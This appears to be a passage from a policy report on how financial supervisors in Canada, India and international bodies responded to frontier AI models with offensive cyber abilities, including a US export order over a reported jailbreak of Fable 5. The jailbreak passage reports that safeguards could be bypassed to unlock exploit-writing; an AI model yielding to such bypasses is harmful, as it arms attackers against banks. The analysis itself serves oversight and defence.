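OSFI wrote in its bulletin that it expects firms' governance to deal adequately with new threats, which its guidelines already required. It listed measures that firms "can consider", but set no deadline and did not ask for a reply. The ECB later asked each large bank for a plan, so it can compare what the banks say they will do. The bulletin gave OSFI no such plans to compare, though its examiners can still check firms against the guidelines.

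The bulletin links to AISI's test of Mythos Preview but doesn't mention that nobody was defending the simulated networks. It states as fact that the model can find flaws, combine them and produce exploits "at machine speed". OSFI infers from this that attackers are more likely to hit several institutions at nearly the same time if those institutions scan for flaws only periodically and patch on a fixed schedule. The ESRB made much the same argument two months later, also without estimating how likely such attacks were.

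OSFI also warned that firms that do not use AI for defence could fall behind attackers who use it. In July it was unclear whether any Canadian bank was using Mythos. The advice was practical even without it, because banks could use weaker public models, which had already helped other companies patch their own code. Bruce Ross, who leads Royal Bank of Canada's AI group, said in June that the industry was building its own AI defences, but he gave no figures in the remarks Reuters quoted.

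### What secrecy achieved

If the bulletin on the website is the one OSFI emailed, it contained little that needed to be kept secret. It identifies no flaw and no weak bank, and its advice that banks should test their backups would not help an attacker. A private email could not have spared the public much alarm either, since newspapers had covered Mythos for weeks and Routledge had discussed it openly the day before.

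A private warning can be more candid than a public one, and the blacked-out passages may have contained something sensitive. But the bulletin's advice depends on suppliers keeping up with faster patching, and OSFI would not have sent the bulletin to software companies it doesn't supervise. Smaller firms that do business with the banks could also have used the advice.

A private warning can also give insiders a different picture from the one the public gets. In the April bulletin, OSFI called frontier AI "a transformation to the threat environment". In the same month it published its yearly risk outlook, which highlighted mortgages and other loans secured on property, non-bank financial companies, and access to funding as its key risks. OSFI probably drafted the outlook before Anthropic's announcement, so the two documents don't strictly contradict each other. But a member of parliament who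 read only the outlook would have underestimated how seriously the supervisor took the new models.

OSFI dated the bulletin only "April 2026", so how long it stayed private is unclear. It may have gone online well before Reuters reported on the email.

Even so, the email left a better record than the American meeting did. It shows which officers OSFI warned, on what day, and part of what it told them. The public had to wait 75 days for the email and received an incomplete version.

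#### The name and the timing

In *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, Stanciuc (2026) found OSFI's mention of Mythos notable because regulators "do not usually name products," although APRA did the same in public a day after OSFI's email. OSFI told Reuters that its approach was "technology-neutral" and that it cared about how firms manage risk. The bulletin mostly supports this, because it uses Mythos as an example and none of the measures depends on that model.

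Reuters sent OSFI questions in early July, and on 13 July OSFI posted a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions may have affected when OSFI published the bulletin but probably not what it contained, because a document with dozens of measures matched to numbered guidelines takes longer than a few days to write.

The second bulletin also did little to make the April warning public, mentioning it in only one sentence. It is mainly about the AI that firms use themselves. For instance, it suggests giving each AI agent its own identity and only the access it needs, so that a hijacked agent can do less damage and staff can trace what it did. It also suggests that firms require their suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI. Only one of its six parts is about using AI in cyber defence, including using frontier models to speed up patching.

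### Canada's public advice

Besides OSFI's guidance, Canadian banks had a public advisory from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, which OSFI's bulletin dates to April, is for organisations of all kinds. The Cyber Centre is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency and advises on cyber defence, but it does not supervise banks.

The Cyber Centre's advice on patching is unusually blunt. It accepted that patching faster would mean testing less, and told organisations to adjust their tolerance for risk and "reduce the length of patch testing prior to deployment". British and European authorities asked firms to patch faster while keeping their systems stable, and left them to work out how to do both.

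This candour is useful, but shortening tests is riskier for a payments system than for an office computer. OSFI's bulletin suits banks better because the regulator asks for "rapid testing" and suggests other protections for systems that a bank can't patch immediately.

The Cyber Centre also warned operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for long periods without connection to outside networks. A water plant may be able to run this way. A bank cut off from other banks can protect its records but can't send most payments, so it would also need a fallback, such as the stand-in facilities the Bank of England is considering.

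The advisory tells readers to assume that attackers "of all levels" may have access to advanced AI tools. This is a defensible assumption for planning because open-weight models improve quickly, but it isn't evidence that ordinary criminals had such tools in April.

On 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated its call for action after a joint statement with its counterparts in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It said frontier models could shorten the time for a response from days or weeks to hours "in some cases", though it gave no example. It also disclosed its part in Project Glasswing. It still called basic measures such as patching, strong login checks and separating important systems defenders' most effective advantage.

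Several documents were in circulation, and even specialists could confuse who had issued them. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's guide, *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, attributes the Cyber Centre's advisory to OSFI. The difference matters to banks because, of the two, only OSFI supervises them.

### From "do no harm" to minimum standards

By the autumn OSFI was less satisfied with its existing guidelines. On 7 October, Chouiekh (2026) reported in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* that OSFI was considering minimum standards because of frontier models and AI agents. The next day it updated its risk outlook, focusing on how frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, supplier and reputational risks, according to CityNews' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

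Routledge explained the change to the law firm Torys in *Q&A With OSFI Superintendent Peter Routledge* (2026). OSFI had followed the principle of "first, do no harm" because it thought banks were used to new technology and would understand it before their supervisor did. He said this approach was now "running into reality" after a year in which AI capabilities had grown extraordinarily fast. He expected AI to be among the top three risks in OSFI's next annual outlook.

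He wants a minimum standard that gives every bank and insurer an equivalent basic level of protection, mainly to maintain confidence. If customers believe that some banks are better protected than others, they may move their money to the ones that look safest, and sudden movements destabilise the system. A loss of confidence is the last step in the ESRB's account of how a crisis could develop, and a common standard would address it more directly than advice that each firm may decline.

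The argument is incomplete, however, because customers can't see how quickly a bank patches its servers and so will judge safety by outages, rumours and size. A minimum standard would help only if it made outages rarer or if people knew about it and trusted it. Routledge's comment in October that resilience is "a competitive advantage" also weakens the argument, since a bank that advertises its superior defences gives customers a reason to leave its rivals.

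He already describes all of OSFI's guidance as a minimum baseline. A new standard would add something only if it were more specific than the current guidelines, for example by setting a deadline for fixing flaws that attackers are already using. In the November interview he had said only that OSFI must "start asking the question".

OSFI has reduced capital requirements for insurers' infrastructure investments and banks' lending to small and medium-sized businesses, because Routledge wants the financial system to take more risk to support economic growth. Lower capital requirements are compatible with stricter cyber standards, since capital does little to keep systems running.

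### India: instructions from the finance minister

Some Asian supervisors had studied AI-enabled attacks before Mythos. OSFI's July bulletin refers readers to a paper on the cyber risks of generative AI that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the city-state's central bank and financial supervisor, published in July 2024. In India, a minister led the response after Mythos appeared.

By 27 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had chaired a meeting with banks about the model. Singh reports in *Why Indian govt is warning banks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI* that the banks were to take pre-emptive steps to secure their IT systems, customer data and financial resources. They were also to report suspicious activity to the authorities immediately and stay in close contact with the relevant agencies.

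The request for immediate reports is the most specific of these and perhaps the most useful, since it lets the authorities warn other banks. But "suspicious activity" is so broad that a large bank's security staff see it every day, and if they report all of it, officials may miss an important report. Singh's account includes no threshold like the one in the American 36-hour rule.

The instructions may have had more force than their general wording suggests. The Indian government owns a majority of several large banks, including State Bank of India, so the finance minister also represents those banks' main shareholder.

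Singh's article cites Anthropic's claims about the model and reports that the company had disclosed unauthorised access to it during testing. That disclosure mattered to banks because restricting access to the model protects them only while it prevents unauthorised use. The article does not mention any Indian test of the model or any independent evidence presented at the meeting. Two industry experts it quotes saw the danger in the speed and scale of familiar crimes such as fraud and phishing. One of them works for Fortinet, which sells security products.

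#### "Fully prepared"

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking supervisor, sent advisories to the firms it regulates. On 5 June its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the RBI was fully prepared for conventional and AI-related cyber threats, according to the Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. The newspaper does not describe what the RBI asked the firms to do.

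Swaminathan's statement is hard to assess because he offered no test result or inspection finding to support it. It also concerned the RBI's own readiness, and a central bank can be well prepared while the banks it supervises are slow to patch. Even the RBI's preparations were incomplete, since he said in the same remarks that it would decide on further steps, including how to use Mythos, once it knew which Indian companies and financial firms were getting access.

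Statements like this may reassure depositors, which has some value when the fear is a loss of confidence. But if an attack on an Indian bank later succeeds, the RBI will have to explain what it meant by "prepared". Macklem's admission in April that nobody knew the full implications was easier to believe, and nothing suggests that it led anyone to withdraw money.

The RBI could publish the advisories with sensitive details removed, and later report how many banks had tested their recovery from an attack. This would better support its claim without exposing any bank.

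The table compares what each authority did.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Evidence cited | What firms were asked to do | Did anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Bank of Canada, with the finance department, OSFI and large financial firms | None made public; the discussion followed Anthropic's announcement | Share information and views | No follow-up reported |
| April and 24 June | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview's reported capabilities; the UK cyber agency's comments on tests; its own threat assessments | Patch more often with shorter tests; separate key systems; prepare to work while disconnected; report incidents | No; the advice is voluntary |
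| 29 April | OSFI | Mythos Preview's capabilities, with a link to AISI's test | Consider faster patching, AI-enabled defences and better-tested recovery | No reply required; examiners can check compliance with existing guidelines |
| 13 July | OSFI | General risks of generative AI and agents | Consider limits on agents' access, human approval of important actions and fallbacks for AI failures | As for the April bulletin |
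| By 27 April | India's finance minister | No independent evidence reported | Secure systems and data; report suspicious activity immediately; coordinate with agencies | No check reported |
| By 5 June | Reserve Bank of India | None reported | Prepare for threats linked to Mythos; details not reported | No findings reported; the RBI said that it was itself prepared |

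## International bodies and the dispute over access to restricted models

In mid-April 2026, finance ministers, central bankers and supervisors met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Many wanted to talk about Mythos Preview, a model that few of the foreign officials had been able to try. Until about a week earlier, most had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, private lending and government debt. Over the next six months, international bodies made some progress towards a common response, but much less on who may use the strongest models, a question the US government largely decided by itself in June.

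### The April meetings

Andrew Bailey attended as governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. He called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said regulators would have to evaluate the threat quickly. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and a former chief of staff to Scott Bessent, said the subject would be "absolutely essential on the international agenda for the next few months".

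Christine Lagarde considered Anthropic a responsible company, but feared what would happen if its model fell into the wrong hands. She said everybody wanted a framework to work within, but she didn't think one existed.

The Irish Times reports that some officials called for a coordinated international response, but some regulators doubted that governments would manage one given geopolitical tensions.

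### What the international bodies produced

#### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB's main publication is a set of twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB published a draft for comment on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), four of the practices concern governance, and the other eight cover how to manage an AI system from proposal to retirement. The FSB also withdrew earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that AI agents do not reason like humans.

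The document mostly covers banks' own use of AI and only briefly discusses outsiders who use AI to attack them. It mentions that some advanced models may make cyber attacks faster and larger, and it lists a weaker ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI. It is therefore more useful to a bank that is installing AI agents than to one that is behind on installing security patches.

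Bailey addressed the threat from attackers more directly in a letter dated 28 August to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB (2026) published it three days later with a summary calling cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier models. In the letter, Bailey urged firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

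Much of this repeated what he had told the British Parliament in July, so the warnings from the FSB and the Bank of England are not independent assessments. But the letter reached governments that had published much less on the subject than the British authorities.

Bailey also wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) quotes his view that supporting safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority. The published summary does not specify the "appropriate steps" that governments should take. The body's members include both the United States and countries that depend on American models, and they may have been unable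 to agree on anything more specific.

The FSB was still considering what it could do itself. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that it was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence, and how they could respond to and recover from severe disruption. Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October. The accompanying reports listed in Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) include the twelve practices but nothing yet from this newer work.

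#### The Basel Committee and the Bank for International Settlements

At its May meeting, the Basel Committee (2026), which writes the international standards for bank supervision, took note of frontier models and said it would monitor them and exchange supervisory insights. It also approved a report on how banks manage technology risk. The report covers only non-malicious incidents, so it could help banks avoid botched updates but offers little guidance on cyberattacks.

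In late September the committee met in Indonesia and agreed to review its framework for operational risk. Jabarpos.id's *Waspada Ancaman AI di Sektor Perbankan Dunia* (2026) reports that the review will focus on the categories of events that cause losses, with particular attention to AI and cyber threats. The review could be valuable if it led banks everywhere to record losses from AI-enabled attacks in the same way, because supervisors would eventually have the loss figures that official warnings have lacked. It is not clear that the committee intends this, and the figures would take years to accumulate.

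In September, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and hosts both the committee and the FSB's staff, published *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper on the threat and policy responses. Yong calls frontier models "a game changer" because they reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack needs, but also sees significant opportunities for defenders.

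#### The G7 and the IMF

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They asked finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

In October, during the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, the G7's finance leaders agreed to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined attack. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* cites a Japanese official as saying that finance ministries and central banks would use the results to test their protocols and revise their manuals. Some exercises may include private firms. The same week, the IMF warned that an AI-enabled attack on a critical service at a financial institution could undermine confidence.

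The exercises are probably the most useful thing the international bodies have agreed on. If an attack stopped payments in several countries, ministries would have to decide within hours whom to call and what to tell the public. Rehearsals can show where that process would fail, regardless of what the latest model can do. But the G7 doesn't include Australia or India, and its members already have some of the world's best-funded cyber agencies.

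| Body | Statement of concern | Published output or agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | Cyber risk is the most immediate concern about frontier models (August) | Twelve practices, mainly for firms' own use of AI (October) |
| Basel Committee | Malicious use may change the speed and scale of incidents (May) | Approved a report on accidental technology failures (May); agreed to review its operational risk framework (September) |
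| Bank for International Settlements | Frontier models are a "game changer" (September) | A paper on threats and policy responses (September) |
| G7 | Officials should assess the effects on financial stability (June) | Agreed to hold tabletop exercises (October) |
| IMF | An AI-enabled attack could undermine confidence (October) | A public discussion with supervisors and Anthropic (October) |

None of these bodies appears to have published new data on AI-enabled attacks against banks. The subject stayed on the agenda, as Katz said it would, but in six months of meetings they produced more descriptions of the threat than measures against it.

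### Who could use the models

By the April meetings, several large American banks besides JPMorganChase were testing Mythos Preview. Ted Pick said Morgan Stanley was working with a beta version, and BNY's chief executive said his bank was testing it too. Executives at a large bank and a financial infrastructure group in Europe told the Financial Times that they had not had a chance to try it. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," said the European banker, who was in talks with Anthropic. "But it is too early to know."

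Supervisors outside the United States had the same difficulty. Most of the European regulators who spoke at the meetings had not been able to test the model. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was still "contemplating what is the right answer". AISI did have access, and by June Canada's Cyber Centre did too, as a participant in Project Glasswing.

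The table shows how access to the restricted models changed over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 April | Mythos Preview: Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| From 9 June | Fable 5: the public, with safeguards. Mythos 5: organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| From 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers | Anthropic, to comply with a US government order against access by foreigners |
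| From 26 June | Mythos 5: approved US organisations. Fable 5: no customers | US Commerce Department |
| Late June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6: a small group of vetted partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: access gradually restored | US Commerce Department, which lifted its order on 30 June |

### The US order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on general release, Anthropic received an order signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, and American banks lost access too. Some press reports later said that Washington had restricted Mythos to US nationals,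 which is roughly what the order required but not its immediate effect.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the government's security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any jailbreak.

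Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives a more alarming account based on public reports. In that account, an American company told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing exploits. The most important disagreement between the two accounts is whether the jailbreak gave people anything they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and the government published no evidence that it was serious.

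Anthropic conceded that users would probably find a more general jailbreak eventually, as with every model on the market. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. This is a persuasive argument against the government's apparent standard, but the concession is also a reminder that safeguards alone can't guarantee that criminals won't misuse a public model.

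#### The legal basis

Export controls normally govern physical goods, software and technical information. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule. He relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

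Mayer Brown's lawyers thought this went further than the department had ever gone, for several reasons:

- **The model as a controlled item.** A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered models' parameters. Nobody had treated a model itself as controlled technology.
- **Remote use as an export.** A customer of Fable 5 sends it text and receives text back, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology changes hands. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now.
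- **The worldwide reach.** The second provision concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including the staff of a Canadian pension fund or a German savings bank.

The lawyers accepted that worries about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. Because the department lifted the order after 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

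#### How the government let go

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department dropped the requirement for both models.

The government has dropped the licence requirement but kept a say in what Anthropic releases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Lutnick, which says that the company agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"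 Fable 5, according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's case was different because the government issued no order. OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do. At their request, it delayed the full launch and first released the model to a small group whose names it shared with them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI presented the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability. A foreign bank was shut out under either arrangement, and the voluntary one gives it no government order to challenge in court.

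### What other governments asked for

The G7 summit opened three days after the order, and the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that European access was in both sides' interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, so she was objecting to Europe's exclusion more than to the controls.

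Nine days later, Lutnick granted an exemption for "trusted partners", the phrase used in the G7 scheme, but he applied it much more narrowly, to American organisations. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, while a French bank had to wait until the department lifted the order altogether.

The order also applied to some of the people best placed to check the models. AISI had helped Anthropic and the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch, and Anthropic's account contains no indication that AISI's British staff were exempt.

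In Australia, Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA told financial firms that frontier AI was also a "sovereign access risk", because a defence built on one foreign model could fail through "a regulatory decision made overseas", as Croft reports. A bank that began using Fable 5 on 9 June to check its code would have lost access on 12 June, without knowing when it would return. Such a bank needs a second model to switch to, which could be an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw it.

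Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. It is less clear how many foreign banks and supervisors have since been able to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions.

### The case for keeping access narrow

Each additional user adds an account that a criminal can take over and an organisation whose staff might misuse the model. Even the small group in April was not completely secure, since Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access during testing. Limiting the number of customers does less to prevent theft of the model itself, which depends on how well the developer protects its own computers.

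Narrow access also gives maintainers time to patch. In April, maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and a general release would have let anyone with an account look for the same ones. That was a very good reason to hold the model back for some weeks. That reason weakens with time, because at the pace of patching so far, open-weight models could catch up before most of the flaws are patched.

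Neither reason supports a restriction based on nationality. As written, the June order would have let an American criminal keep his Fable 5 account but cut off a supervised bank in Milan. A rule based on who the customers are and what they want to do would have dealt with foreign spies, whom officials may have considered the main danger, with less harm to everyone else.

### The case for wider access

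A foreign bank can benefit from what others find in shared software even without access to a restricted model. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux, the patch protects a bank in Mumbai as well as one in New York. But no partner will examine the Mumbai bank's own programs or network setup, so lack of access hurts a bank most there. Weaker public models can fill part of the gap.

Access would help small banks less than it may seem. A lender with three security specialists could run Mythos 5 on its systems and find more problems than it has the staff to fix. It might gain more from a shared service that checks the findings and identifies the ones that matter, like the industry schemes that the ESRB wants to extend.

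Supervisors have the best claim to access. They are asking banks to spend money and accept outages because of what these models can do, and many have had to rely on the developers' claims or on AISI. A public laboratory needs only a few accounts and can use them under tight controls, so letting it test a model adds very little risk of theft or misuse. Governments could have agreed in June to allow such testing, even if they disagreed about access for banks.

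#### The ESRB's call for "adequate and proportionate" access

The ESRB adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off. The warning calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. The ESRB argues that this would reduce the EU's disadvantage against other jurisdictions and prevent a similar gap between member states. According to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, the ESRB also wanted the EU to build its own expertise and "strategic autonomy".

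The ESRB has a good case on dependence, since the June order had just shown that one official in Washington could cut off every European user. But it addressed its call to European authorities, none of which can grant access to an American model. It also did not explain how much access would be proportionate.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) objected to arrangements that would give access only to certain kinds of institution or only in selected jurisdictions, because they would split the EU's single market in finance. The objection is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a staged release. If a developer can safely admit twenty European organisations in the first month, it makes sense to choose the main payment systems and clearing houses, whose failure would hurt everyone. Treating all institutions equally would mean either admitting thousands at once or making the most important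 ones wait. The ESRB's objection is stronger against an arrangement that becomes permanent, or one that includes large banks in Paris and leaves out equally important institutions in Warsaw.

### Anthropic's proposals in Bangkok

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, spoke in October on an IMF panel in Bangkok with senior officials from the Swiss financial supervisor, the Bank for International Settlements and Brazil's central bank. Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026) reports that he asked governments for rules they could enforce. He said testing, transparency and voluntary cooperation were good but not enough for risks that could be catastrophic for the financial system or for people's lives.

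He also wanted governments, technology companies and financial institutions to spend the next 12 months finding and fixing flaws together. In his view, defenders still have an advantage because users must pass identity checks, like those a bank makes on new customers, before they can use some of the most powerful capabilities. He proposed the 12 months as time to prepare and did not predict a major attack at the end of them.

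Anthropic has a commercial interest in these proposals. It sells AI to banks and has announced partnerships to bring its models into financial services and other regulated industries. It already tests its models and checks who uses the most dangerous functions, so a law requiring both would add less to its costs than to a smaller competitor's. Such a law would burden developers of open-weight models most, because they can't check the identity of everyone who downloads a copy.

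However, enforceable rules would also bind Anthropic, and the request is consistent with the company's statement in June, when the government shut off its models. Anthropic accepted then that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Officials can agree with that whatever they think of Anthropic's motives, because the June order didn't tell the company's users why the service was shut off or when it would return.

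The 12 months are harder to justify. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag suggests that the advantage from identity checks could run out sooner, and slow patching suggests that defenders will need longer. A better US law could protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June, but access for banks in Frankfurt and Mumbai would still depend just as much on decisions made in Washington.

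## How to judge whether a response is proportionate

A measure is proportionate to the risk if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Nobody has good figures for either the harm or the cost in the case of frontier AI, but a simple formula can show how likely a disaster would have to be to justify a particular measure.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance of a major cyber event in any one year, and L the loss it would cause. A measure costs C a year and prevents a share r of that loss. It pays for itself if

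p × r × L > C.

Suppose L is $20 billion, four times the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike failure to Fortune 500 companies, and r is 10%. The measure then saves $2 billion if the event happens. If the measure costs $200 million a year, p has to be at least 10%, or about one such event a decade. If it costs $20 million a year and works equally well, 1% is enough.

| Yearly cost | Share of the loss prevented | Yearly chance needed to break even |
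|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 1% |
| $20 million | 2% | 5% |
| $200 million | 10% | 10% |
| $200 million | 2% | 50% |

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on whether a measure is worthwhile. Someone who puts p at 2% and someone who puts it at 8% should both accept the $20 million measure in the first row and reject the two that cost $200 million. This helps explain why sceptics of Anthropic's claims and worried officials can both want faster patching.

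Many of the measures supervisors suggested also help against ordinary ransomware and botched updates. Suppose a $200 million measure saves $150 million a year in this way. Its protection against the AI threat then needs to be worth only $50 million, so the break-even chance falls from 10% to 2.5%.

It's easy to overstate r, which should include only losses that the response prevents and that firms would not have prevented anyway. A letter telling banks to do what they had already planned has an r close to zero, and so does an action plan that nobody carries out.

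### How evidence should change the estimate

Suppose officials start with p at 2%, then get a test result that is three times as likely if a major event is coming as if it isn't. To update p, they write 2% as odds of 2 to 98 and multiply the first number by three. The new odds are 6 to 98, which is a probability of 6 ÷ 104, or about 5.8%.

The measures in the example that prevent 10% of the loss are worth $40 million a year at 2% and about $115 million at 5.8%. In both cases, they are worth buying if they cost $20 million but not if they cost $200 million.

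If a second laboratory independently gets an equally strong result, the odds rise to 18 to 98, which makes p about 15.5%, and the $200 million version becomes worthwhile. But if a second official only repeats the first laboratory's report, p stays at 5.8%. Anyone who counts that official's statement as new evidence will approve a $200 million measure that is worth only $115 million.

The factor of three is also invented, and real evidence can be stronger or weaker. A company with a model to sell might announce impressive results whether or not banks are in serious danger, so its announcement should change the estimate less than a test by a laboratory with nothing to sell. Even a good test can be weak evidence about banks, because a model might be able to take over an undefended network whether or not it could get past a bank's security team.

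A lack of disasters is also evidence, but it builds up slowly. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is either 20% or 1%. Eight months without one would be about 87% as likely if the chance were 20% as if it were 1%. No AI-enabled attack on a bank was publicly confirmed between April and December, but that is only slightly reassuring.

### Where officials got their evidence

In late April, Verena Ross, who chairs the European Securities and Markets Authority, said that AI could speed up cyber attacks and that her agency was asking the firms it supervises about their defences. Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026) described her as joining "a chorus of warnings". The number of officials giving warnings did not add to the public evidence about Mythos Preview, which at that point consisted mainly of Anthropic's own account and AISI's first test.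 The agency's questions were a sensible response because they could produce evidence about firms that neither source contained.

The earliest reactions seem to have relied on Anthropic alone. Bessent and Powell met the American bank chiefs before AISI had published anything, and the Bank of Canada's meeting three days later also followed Anthropic's announcement. No independent evidence for the Indian finance minister's instructions has been reported. Writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Shah objects that the banks at the American meeting cannot verify the grounds for the warning they received there, though they could face lawsuits over it.

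From late April onwards, official warnings relied heavily on AISI's tests. The British authorities had the results when they wrote their joint statement, Canada's OSFI linked to one of the tests in its bulletin, and McCarthy Hockey of Australia's APRA cited AISI in June. The only chart of model performance in the ESRB's report comes from an AISI post of 13 May. The ECB then cited the ESRB's warning in its letter to banks, and so did the Central Bank of Cyprus. A bank executive in Cyprus could therefore have read four or five official warnings that all drew on one laboratory's tests.

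The ESRB's warning mentions the ECB's letter, whose annex lists 13 pieces of guidance from public bodies and industry groups, five of them British. This is a normal way to coordinate advice, but the number of documents recommending faster patching doesn't measure the threat. The ESRB's finding that the evidence on the models was consistent also means less if several of the sources have the same origin.

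Some official evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic or AISI. Australian, American and euro area supervisors found weaknesses in banks' own defences.

The evidence about models has improved too. After AISI's December test on a hardened network, officials had a better case for expensive measures than they would have had in April.

### What the rule leaves out

#### The value of waiting

The break-even rule compares acting now with never acting. But officials can often wait, and waiting has some value if they can't recover the money they would spend and they expect to know more soon. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for decisions about natural environments.

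The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the concept with the example of a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest rules out preserving it later, whereas waiting keeps both choices open. If next year's research may show that the forest is very valuable, that is a good reason to wait, even if clearing it looks slightly better on today's figures.

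Suppose a stand-in payment facility, like those the Bank of England is considering, costs $400 million, would be useful for five years, and would prevent 10% of a $20 billion loss. Suppose also that the yearly chance of that loss is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The facility would then save an expected $200 million or $20 million a year, which averages $110 million. Building it now would save an expected $550 million over five years, or $150 million after subtracting its cost.

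Now suppose they could wait a year and find out which chance is right. They would build only if it was 10%, in which case the facility would save $800 million over the remaining four years, or $400 million after its cost. There is a one-in-two chance of this, so waiting is worth $200 million on average. That is $50 million better than building now, even though payments go unprotected for a year. But if finding out took two years, waiting would be worth only $100 million, and they should build immediately.

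Officials who want to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and when. In a chapter on this question, the OECD points out that delay gains nothing if more information won't settle the matter, and warns that damage can grow during the wait, as it might with climate change. A successful attack can't be undone, and depositors who have lost confidence may not come back.

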